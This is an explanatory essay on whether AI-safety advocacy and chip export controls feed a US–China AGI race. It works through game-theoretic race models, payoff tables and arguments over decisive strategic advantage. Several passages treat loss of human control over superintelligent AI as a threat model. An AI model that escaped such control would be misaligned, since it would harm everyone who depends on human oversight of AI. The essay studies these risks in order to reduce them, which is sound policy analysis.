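# AI governance advocacy, national-security framing and the US–China AI race

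## The question and the background it needs

AI governance means shaping the laws, norms and institutions that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many people in the field believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Since the late 2010s, some of them have taken that concern to US national-security officials. They have warned about how the balance of power would change if one country were first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They have argued for limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, and a few have called for a state programme to build AGI, or for threats to stop a rival from building it. Critics say this work stokes a race between the United States and China, which increases the danger the advocates are worried about. Defenders say the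 race would exist without the advocates and that their work makes it safer.

### One grant and its two kinds of effect

A simple example shows what the dispute is about. A foundation that wants to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe gives a grant to a think tank in Washington. The think tank's staff use it to trace how restricted AI chips get into China, write proposals for tighter controls, and explain them to officials and congressional aides. They focus on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, which comes mainly from advanced chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects from a handful of manufacturers, so a government can hope to count them and stop them at a border.

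Real grants are much like this one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025) announced a study of why companies and smugglers get around existing controls, and a plan for stronger enforcement across US security agencies. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, makes grants to reduce global catastrophic risks. By February 2026 the initiative was examining Washington's decision to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. The institute's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the sales would help Chinese firms make up for their shortage of compute and would not keep those firms on American chips, which was the stated purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records an earlier and much larger grant, made in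 2019, of $55 million over five years to launch a think tank on security and new technologies.

The funder of the chip project can assess much of what it is paying for. It can ask whether officials read the think tank's work, whether better enforcement would leave Chinese developers with less compute, and how much longer those developers would then need to match American systems. A long delay would give the leading developers more time for safety work, meaning research and testing to keep AI systems doing what people want. These estimates are rough, but people know what sort of evidence bears on them.

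How China would respond to the tighter controls is disputed. Its leaders might read them as an attempt to hold the country down, decide that they cannot let the US get AGI first, and push their companies to go faster with less care. They might also react very little. A race, in the sense that matters for safety, is competition in which each side gives up some safety to avoid finishing second. A project's race effect is the change it makes to risk by strengthening or weakening rivalry between states, and its direct benefit is the change it makes to risk apart from that. The two overlap slightly, because a lead over China might also make American developers relax. The cleanest way to separate them is to count the time gained from the rival's chip shortage as direct benefit, and any change in how hard either side competes as race effect. The grant's net effect on risk is the sum of the two.

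Funders ran into this problem early. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which dates from late 2020, calls it "sign uncertainty": doubt about whether reaching a goal would be good or bad at all, on top of the usual doubt about whether anyone can reach it. Tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might lower the risk of catastrophe, or it might favour developers in countries with weaker safety standards. A small calculation in the same piece shows what such doubt costs. Take a grant of $1 million with a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units. Now move 20 points of probability from "nothing" to "100 units of harm":

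0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20

The grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt, but it has lost half its value. If harm were as likely as help, it would have no value. The foundation faced this kind of doubt more often in AI governance than in some of its other areas, such as technical research, and often decided against pursuing a goal because of it.

### From advocacy to catastrophe

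Four links connect the think tank's report to the chance of a catastrophe.

1. Advocacy changes policy or perception. Officials tighten a rule that they would otherwise have left alone, or people in both capitals come to see AI as a contest between states. The measure is counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the advocates.
2. The rival responds. "China" is shorthand for a government, many companies and their researchers, who need not all react alike. They may speed up, build their own chips, retaliate somewhere else, carry on as before or propose talks.
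3. Rivalry changes safety effort. A developer with a competitor close behind may test less and release sooner.
4. Safety effort changes the chance of catastrophe. More care makes it less likely, one hopes, that people lose control of a powerful system.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that rivalry could undermine AI safety. They reason that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so a race would shorten the time for safety research and draw money and people away from it. A race would also make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety, and it would encourage secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks. The three dangers they identify are loss of control, a rival overtaking the United States, and a war brought on by the race. The rival's response could lead directly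 to war without any lapse in safety, so the race effect includes some harm that does not depend on the later links.

The direct benefit depends on the two ends of the chain, since the think tank has to change a rule and the extra safety work has to make AI less dangerous. The race effect also depends on the links in between. An error about any link can reverse the decision on the grant. For example, a funder might reject the think tank because it expects tighter controls to make Beijing race harder. If Beijing had already decided to go as fast as it could, the controls would not have increased its effort, and the funder would have given up the benefit for nothing. Or the funder could be right about Beijing but wrong about how rivalry affects safety effort. Alarm about a rival might lead a government to require testing and security that companies had avoided, in which case a stronger rivalry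 would mean more safety.

The ends of the chain are also easy to misjudge. A think tank without influence does neither good nor harm, whatever China thinks. If a think tank's readers remember that AI is powerful but forget that it is dangerous, it may help bring about a crash programme it never wanted. Rendall and colleagues point out that safety work could make governments and companies complacent if it appears to succeed in getting AGI to follow human aims.

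### Why the prize looks so large

Some beliefs affect every link, especially beliefs about how capable AI will become and how soon. AGI is the nearer milestone, and people define it differently. Rendall and colleagues define it as AI that matches the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, and they note that a few experts think it has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI systems able to do AI research could build better successors, which would then build even better ones.

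*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three views of what advanced AI will lead to. On the "dominance" view, whoever automates AI research first will pull further and further ahead, because better AI also does better research. The leader then uses its AI for weapons and industry until it can easily disarm its opponents. This is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in AI large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. People who hold the "extinction" view mostly agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they doubt that anyone will be able to control it. On the "replacement" view, AI takes over a large share of human work without overturning the balance of power or civilisation. Many experts hedge between these views.

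The chip grant looks different under each of these views. To someone who expects dominance, keeping compute from China may help to settle who runs the world. Someone who expects extinction cares little which country's laboratory loses control first, and values the grant for any delay it brings. If AI is merely a very useful technology, chip controls look more like ordinary trade policy, in which a modest advantage has to be weighed against lost sales. The former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman similarly argue that many decisions about chip controls depend on whether one thinks superintelligence is close, a point that Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* takes up.

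### Who argues for what

Four kinds of advocacy matter for the dispute. One is warning governments that AGI may be near and could shift power between states. Another is calling for export controls, which bar or limit sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them, like those the United States imposed on China in October 2022. A third is proposing that a state build AGI itself, or direct the companies that do, on the model of the wartime Manhattan Project. The fourth is arguing for deterrence, in which AI powers hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance.

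All four lend themselves to national-security framing, the habit of presenting AI mainly as a matter of state power and threats from rivals. That makes it hard to tell from the words alone which group is speaking. Safety advocates want to lower the risk that AI harms humanity, whoever builds it. Security hawks want the United States to stay ahead of China, and would want this even if AI itself posed no danger. AI companies want to sell products and avoid rules, whatever else they believe. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) found that some of the people behind that year's public warnings were motivated by far-future risks, some by present harms, and others by revenue or national security.

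Chip controls bring the groups together. In *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith (2026), a hawk, told a Senate committee that the controls matter for American technological and economic strength as well as for security. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that democracies must lead in AI and credits the controls with protecting their lead in compute. According to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, the senator behind one set of chip limits called them an "America First amendment", while Nvidia, which wanted to keep selling, used the label "doomers" against people who fear that AI could destroy humanity.

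Nonzero's *The China Chip Rorschach Test*, a newsletter essay of December 2025, counts the AI safety community as overwhelmingly hawkish on China, at least in its support for chip limits. Its example is the safety writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who holds that AI will be central to economic, military and strategic supremacy whatever other dangers it brings. A hawk with no interest in AI safety could have written the same. The companies, for their part, do not agree among themselves. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* sets Anthropic's support for controls beside Nvidia's view that they are "misguided", and describes other firms that invoke China mainly to fend off regulation. (Transformer's main funder is the former Open Philanthropy, whose grantees also figure in the story.)

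These differences affect who deserves credit or blame. If hawks would have won the same controls by themselves, the foundation's grant changed little, for better or worse. Safety advocates in particular are accused of using their access to the White House to cast AI as a new arms race, a charge that Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) makes bluntly. Many safety advocates and some of their funders come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

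### The main positions

Those who think that advocacy feeds the race hold that China has not yet committed to a sprint for superintelligence, and that American talk and American controls could push it into one. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, and Transformer warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" of US controls and Chinese retaliation, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that the American approach could upend progress towards a global safety framework. Their opponents reply that the race exists anyway, since governments and companies have their own reasons to compete, and that a lead improves safety because a country well ahead has room to slow down. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*,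 want to extend the American lead to gain time to manage risks and leverage in negotiations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that his fear of a race and his support for export controls "aren't really opposed", and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. These disagreements are about facts, and better evidence could narrow them. Other people suspect that the evidence will never be good enough. Some of them hold that if nobody can predict whether a project will inflame rivalry or calm it, each is equally likely, so the expected race effect is zero and the project should be judged on its direct benefit. Others answer that the net effect cannot be determined, because there are substantial reasons on both sides and no principled way to weigh them, and that calling the chances equal claims knowledge nobody has. Some of this second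 group would still fund the think tank based on the consequences they can judge, a method called bracketing, while others would give the project no credit at all.

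## How models connect rivalry to safety

The third link in the chain is the effect of rivalry on safety effort. Game theorists have built several models of this effect, and later papers repeatedly refer to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it gives a rule of thumb for projects that slow a rival down but also make it more hostile.

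### A race in one formula

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner switches on its AI, which works as planned with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

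A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival wins safely instead. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how widely the teams' capabilities vary, which determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. A small cut in safety seldom changes the winner when μ is large, because the teams are usually far apart, but it often does when μ is small and they are close together.

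In one case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the state of AI research, where people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All the teams are then in the same position, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a level of safety that no team wants to depart from as long as the others keep to it.

At that level each team wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it on average, and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so each win it takes from a rival gains it se. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

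se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

If μ/(ne) comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. This agrees with the solution in the paper.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 0.6, safety is 0.83 and the chance of disaster is 17%. Raising e to 0.8 cuts safety to 0.63 and more than doubles the chance of disaster. If the advocacy that raised enmity also raised μ to 1.2, safety would be 0.75, still worse than at the start. With μ at 1.2 and e at only 0.7, safety would be 0.86, slightly better than at the start. For a fixed number of teams, safety depends only on the ratio of μ to e, so advocacy that raises both improves safety only if μ rises by the larger proportion.

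### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for the case where each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. Each team then chooses a safety level s = x/(ne − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take most of the risks.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. Its average payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it stayed behind. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e before the second team benefits from trying to overtake it.

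For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| μ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 25% | 56% | 52% |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 14% | 53% | 47% |

Risk is lowest under complete ignorance, a result the paper calls "the curse of too much information". The table also shows an exception to the rule of thumb. Going from the top row to the third row raises the risk when nobody knows anything and when everybody knows everything, but lowers it slightly when each team knows only about itself. In that case μ has to outpace 1 + e, which grows proportionally more slowly than e, so added enmity increases the risk less.

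More teams usually mean more danger. With μ = 1, e = 0.6 and no information, five teams would choose a safety level of 0.33, compared with 0.83 for two. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

### Do chip controls raise μ?

Armstrong and colleagues write that μ is "largely determined by the technology", and their only suggestion for raising it is to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. The paper therefore gives little support to the interpretation that export controls raise μ by making raw capability count for more.

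The reading also poorly matches what chip controls do. In the model, μ sets the range of capability for every team, while a chip ban lowers only one side's capability. A ban also doesn't reduce what a developer gains by skipping a safety test, and it might increase that gain, because safety tests use the same scarce chips as training.

Chip controls are better modeled as a change in the lead, Δ, than as a change in μ. Suppose that both sides know who is ahead and by how much, the United States leads by 0.3, and enmity is 0.6. The leader's safety is then 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Controls that widen the lead to 0.4 raise safety to 0.67, but if they also raise enmity to 0.8, safety stays at 0.5. The rule of thumb therefore still holds with the lead in place of μ, as long as the controls restrict the side that is behind. It also relies on two strong assumptions: the team with the higher score always wins,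 and only the winner's AI can do harm.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax both assumptions. In their model, a better score improves a state's odds without guaranteeing victory, and "decisiveness" is the strength of this effect. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more, so cutting corners gains little and states take few risks. Higher decisiveness usually means more danger. In one example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. If the losing side's tests can also cause a disaster, both sides take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

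In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, enmity may be high because two states are already bitter rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing would be terrible whoever won. Few states would take great risks to be first with a slightly better tank, even against an old enemy. Advocates who warn that AGI will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage therefore raise enmity in the model's sense, even if they say nothing hostile about China. If they also claim that AGI is close and the way to it is clear, they raise decisiveness too. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that unfounded hype about fast, certain progress could add needless risk. Their example, the excitement over language models, now looks like a poor one, but the mechanism does not depend on it.

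These models also allow for differences between regimes. If democracies care more about avoiding a disaster than autocracies do, a democracy will still choose less safety against an autocratic rival than against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy cutting corners on safety.

### Frustrated laggards

In these models, each state makes one choice and the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. The most powerful version a state can build is also the most dangerous, but a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without any risk of disaster.

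A wide gap between the two rivals can then be either safer or more dangerous than a tie. A laggard that strongly fears losing, and whose cruder technology has a fair chance of working, will risk using it. Catching up lets this laggard get the same performance more safely, so the risk falls. A laggard that can tolerate losing, or has no real chance of success, waits and becomes willing to take risks only if it catches up.

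Stafford and colleagues find that, under certain conditions on the risks and the pace of learning, the product of enmity and the effectiveness of the laggard's technology determines whether a gap between competitors is more dangerous than a tie. The gap is more dangerous when this product is above a threshold, and less dangerous when it is below. If the product is no more than twice the risk of a cautious deployment, nobody takes any risk, whether there is a gap or a tie.

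In these models, the effect of the chip grant from the previous section depends on the level of enmity. If enmity is moderate, controls that keep China behind make the race safer. If enmity is high and China is close enough to gamble, the same controls may make the race more dangerous, unless they push China so far back that it gives up. Stafford and colleagues consider such a case, in which the US or China leads in autonomous weapons, and note that outsiders might reduce the risk by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull away. They also warn against applying the result too freely, since building trust or persuading both sides not to deploy might work better. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk, though most other parameters can either raise or lower it.

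Their model also suggests that the direct benefit of the grant, more time for safety research, may not always reduce risk. In one example with enmity at 0.3, states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%, but can settle on holding it back if the chance is above about 20%. Research that cuts the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk, because states would deploy a version they would otherwise have held back. A larger improvement would still reduce the risk, and at high enmity even modest improvements are more likely to, because states deploy the dangerous version anyway. These results all assume that the two states reach the safest equilibrium available to them.

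### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

A simpler way to describe the race is to give each country only two choices, to hold back or to race. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. Here are some made-up payoffs, with country A's first in each pair:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
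| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1.

Now add a danger of losing control of the AI. Suppose that it costs both countries 2 points on average as soon as either of them races. Every outcome except mutual restraint gets worse by 2:

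| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B races, A still prefers to race, since the danger is there anyway. But if B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. With a shared loss of L points, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do so is at least 1/L, which is one half in this table and would be one quarter if the loss were 4.

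This is why warnings about shared loss of control can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each government prefers to hold back if the other does, provided that both believe the warnings and each thinks the other does. A warning about a decisive strategic advantage can restore the dilemma. If it raises the reward for racing alone by 2 points, A again prefers to race when B holds back (4 against 3). A briefing that contains both warnings therefore gives its readers reasons both to hold back and to race.

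Katzke and Futerman, whose "Manhattan Trap" argument opposes a state AGI project, hold that the contest over superintelligence is already a trust dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, think that whether it is one depends on the parameters. In their model, two states choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The states' choice depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and the harm from losing control of it. A disaster can be far worse than a rival's victory in this model, whereas in the Armstrong model it is never worse than a rival's victory at maximum enmity.

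This leads to four situations. If losing control would do very great harm, both states pause even without trusting each other. If it would do little harm, both race, especially when they are nearly tied. Between these extremes, the states either face a trust dilemma or the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. A smaller prize for the winner and moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible both make a joint pause easier.

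Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing because polls and expert statements show rising concern. Most of that evidence concerns the public and researchers, whereas a moratorium in their model depends on governments being worried. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model shows that pausing can serve a state's own interests, but not that it does so now.

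### Racing and pacing

A pause is easier to sustain when each side can see the other break it and respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. In their model, there is no risk of disaster until the more capable company's AI advances beyond safety knowledge. After that, both companies face a risk that may grow with the gap. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

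The results depend on the level of danger. When it is low, the companies race and cannot sustain a joint pace that matches safety. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing flat out no longer is. In the middle range both are possible, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, much as in a trust dilemma.

Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the companies' top speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The middle range then runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α. With g = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1, it runs from 0.5 to 1. In an example inside that range, a leader gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down while its rival never does. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

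Greater enmity, whose nearest equivalent in this formula is β, can make pacing possible at a lower level of danger. If the danger is constant once AI outruns safety, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the bottom of the middle range from 0.5 to 0.25, because each company suffers more from the other's progress when both race, which makes racing together worth less. In the Armstrong model, more enmity always increases the danger. The results differ because the companies here see each other's moves and can respond immediately.

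Secrecy removes much of that protection. A company that hides its newest systems until release can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing may then survive only if that delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but governments can hide more than companies can, and for longer.

### How much a race could cost

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much is lost when AI companies race. It models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable. In the model, the period lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe if the companies race, compared with 69 months and a 6% chance if they follow a common rule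 that maximises their joint value.

These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the 18 months in advance, adjusting the strength of the contest until racing produces that figure. The common rule nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06% of compute. If the rule can delay AI by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%. If the chance starts at 25% instead of 75%, the full rule lowers it to about 4%.

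The comparisons within the model are more useful. Companies race because each wants the prize for leading and counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. With the 75% figure, removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after companies already count all of the danger they add closes 39%, because the two motives multiply each other. One company slowing down alone reduces the risk fairly little. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

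Adding a rival raises the risk most when there are few. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. With four or more, the companies already spend as much on research as the model allows, so another rival or a stronger motive can't add much risk. This helps the defenders of chip controls if they are right that the race is already at full speed. But the model covers only companies in one country, so it doesn't show how a government would react to controls.

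### People playing the race

These models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race game in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

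*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeats the game with language models as players and gives the payoffs. A Safe move earned 1 point against a Safe move and 0.6 against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe move earned 2.4 points against a Safe move and 2 against an Unsafe one. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, or half of it after a tie, but could then lose everything. The chance of losing everything was the fraction of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

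In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Mutual restraint was fragile even at 90%, because a player could do better by choosing Unsafe once against a Safe opponent. That single move would win the whole prize but carry a 10% chance of losing it, for an average of about 99 points.

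Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered predictions that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest analyses, the odds were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high.

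The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. Among players who had just seen two Safe moves, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and barely (p = 0.048). Among players who had just made an Unsafe move, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment also has no shared catastrophe, since a setback hurts only the player who suffers it. The experiment is decent evidence that people respond to recklessness with recklessness, but it only weakly suggests that a country will take more risks because controls have put it behind.

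The language models are no substitute for more people. Pham and colleagues found that models that could reproduce a game's rules often failed to keep track of its state, and that describing the same game in different but equivalent terms could change their choices.

### What advocacy moves, and what the models leave out

These models don't include advocates, so the following table is an interpretation. It shows which parameter each kind of advocacy would probably change and what the models would then imply.

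| Advocacy | Parameter and direction | Implication for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that AGI will bring dominance | Enmity and the winner's advantage go up | Usually worse |
| Claims that AGI is near and the way to it is clear | Decisiveness goes up | Usually worse |
| Warnings that everyone could lose control | The perceived cost of disaster goes up | Better, if both sides believe them |
| Chip export controls | The leader's lead goes up; enmity may go up | Better if the lead grows by the larger proportion; worse if a capable laggard gambles |
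| A state AGI project | The number of teams goes down if companies merge; enmity and secrecy go up | Could go either way |
| Deterrence by threatened sabotage | The reward for racing alone goes down; enmity may go up | Better if the threat is stable and each side can see what the other is doing |

The models treat a country as a single player with one set of preferences. Real governments contain agencies that want larger budgets and politicians who fear looking weak, and either might welcome news of a dangerous rival. The models also leave out the possibility that alarm about a rival leads to stricter safety rules.

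The models also cover either states or companies, though the actual race has both. In the Armstrong model with μ = 1, e = 0.6 and no information, two countries choose a safety of 0.83. With six companies instead, three in each country, safety drops to 0.28. Companies in the same country might feel less enmity towards each other than towards foreign ones, which would make the drop smaller, but they also compete for the same customers and staff. A funder worried about Beijing's reaction could therefore be focusing on the smaller part of the problem.

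The models' most serious omission may be misperception, because advocacy works by changing what people believe. The players in these models may not know each other's capabilities, but they agree on how hostile they are to each other and how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival expects a decisive race, even if it does not expect one itself. Their history of the missile race shows how wrong such beliefs can be. In October 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and back down. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and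 the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than a thousand.

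## Warnings about the strategic stakes of AGI

Warnings about AGI, like Khrushchev's boast about his missiles, work by changing what governments believe about a rival and a weapon they cannot see, although the people who issue the warnings are usually sincere. The warnings rest on three premises: AGI is near ("short timelines"), progress may be sudden ("fast takeoffs"), and whoever is first may dominate ("decisive strategic advantage"). Transformer reports that all three became popular under these names in US policy circles after ChatGPT was released in 2022. Some people conclude that every country should stop together, and others that the United States should build AGI first.

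### One warning, two conclusions

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved earlier, and many experts now expect AGI within a decade. For people who fear losing control of AI, a near date means that safety research will not be ready in time, so developers should wait for it. For those who mainly fear Beijing, it means that a country that falls behind now may have no time to recover.

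The prospect of sudden progress is likewise a reason both to stop and to hurry. More than half of the experts in the survey gave at least a 50% chance that, within five years of AI overtaking people, technology would advance more than ten times faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of his essays. At that speed, a developer might not notice a dangerous flaw until it was too late to fix, but a lead of a few months could also grow into an enormous one.

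The premise about dominance seems to favor racing, but it also raises doubts about whether the winner would control the AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it becomes so powerful that factories, alliances and armies no longer matter. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue, in describing a "Manhattan Trap", that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous.

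What decides between the two conclusions is a further premise, about whether a rival will keep its word and whether anyone can check. In the previous section's made-up payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, a race −1 and, for a believer in dominance, racing alone 4, so trust by itself is not enough. But suppose that inspectors would catch a cheat in time for the other side to race too, with probability d. Cheating is then worth

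4(1 − d) − d = 4 − 5d,

which is less than 3 once d is above one fifth. If racing alone were worth 19 points instead of 4, d would have to be above four fifths.

All three premises therefore make verification harder. A near date leaves little time to set up inspections, sudden progress leaves little time to respond to a violation, and a bigger prize requires more reliable inspectors. An advocate who persuades officials of all three without offering a way to check on China has given them a strong case for racing, unless they think the danger of losing control is so great that racing alone would also be a disaster.

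Nobody knows how well verification could work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept enough monitoring. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors could not easily track. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures. This work would be useful even to people who expect to race, because they would learn from it whether they have an alternative.

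### The case for a lead

Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for reaching AGI first in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. The chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, starts from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead might even let a country find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

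Aschenbrenner expected China to "wake up" once it saw AI automating software engineers, companies worth $10 trillion and trillion-dollar computing clusters, though he did not claim that it was already racing. He thought China could then catch up by building faster, since it had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. It could also steal the key algorithms, or a finished AGI, from American companies with poor security. If he is right that AI progress itself will alert Beijing, warning Washington adds little to the race. But he gives little evidence about Chinese decision-making.

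The lead also serves as a safety margin. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may have to pause for perhaps six months when progress is fastest, or divert much of their compute to safety research. A country two years ahead could pause that long and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would lose first place, so it would probably not pause at all. He calls using up part of the lead in this way "cashing in", and the Armstrong model relies on the same mechanism.

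He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful" because of breakout, the danger that one side secretly starts a crash programme. He argues that the nuclear treaties of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain anything by secretly building a few more. A ban on all nuclear weapons would be unstable, since the first country to break it could threaten everyone else. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, an AI treaty would be unstable for the same reason. He proposes instead that the United States win first and negotiate afterwards. Once China can see that it has lost, the United States would offer to leave it alone and share the benefits, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

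The weakest part of this plan is the period before the offer. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, because everyone who is behind will see that time is running out to disable the leader's computers. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan requires China to hold back during that period, and then either give in or be defeated with acceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead to improve safety. This last objection is the most serious one for the safety argument, because a lead improves safety only if the people who hold it want to slow down.

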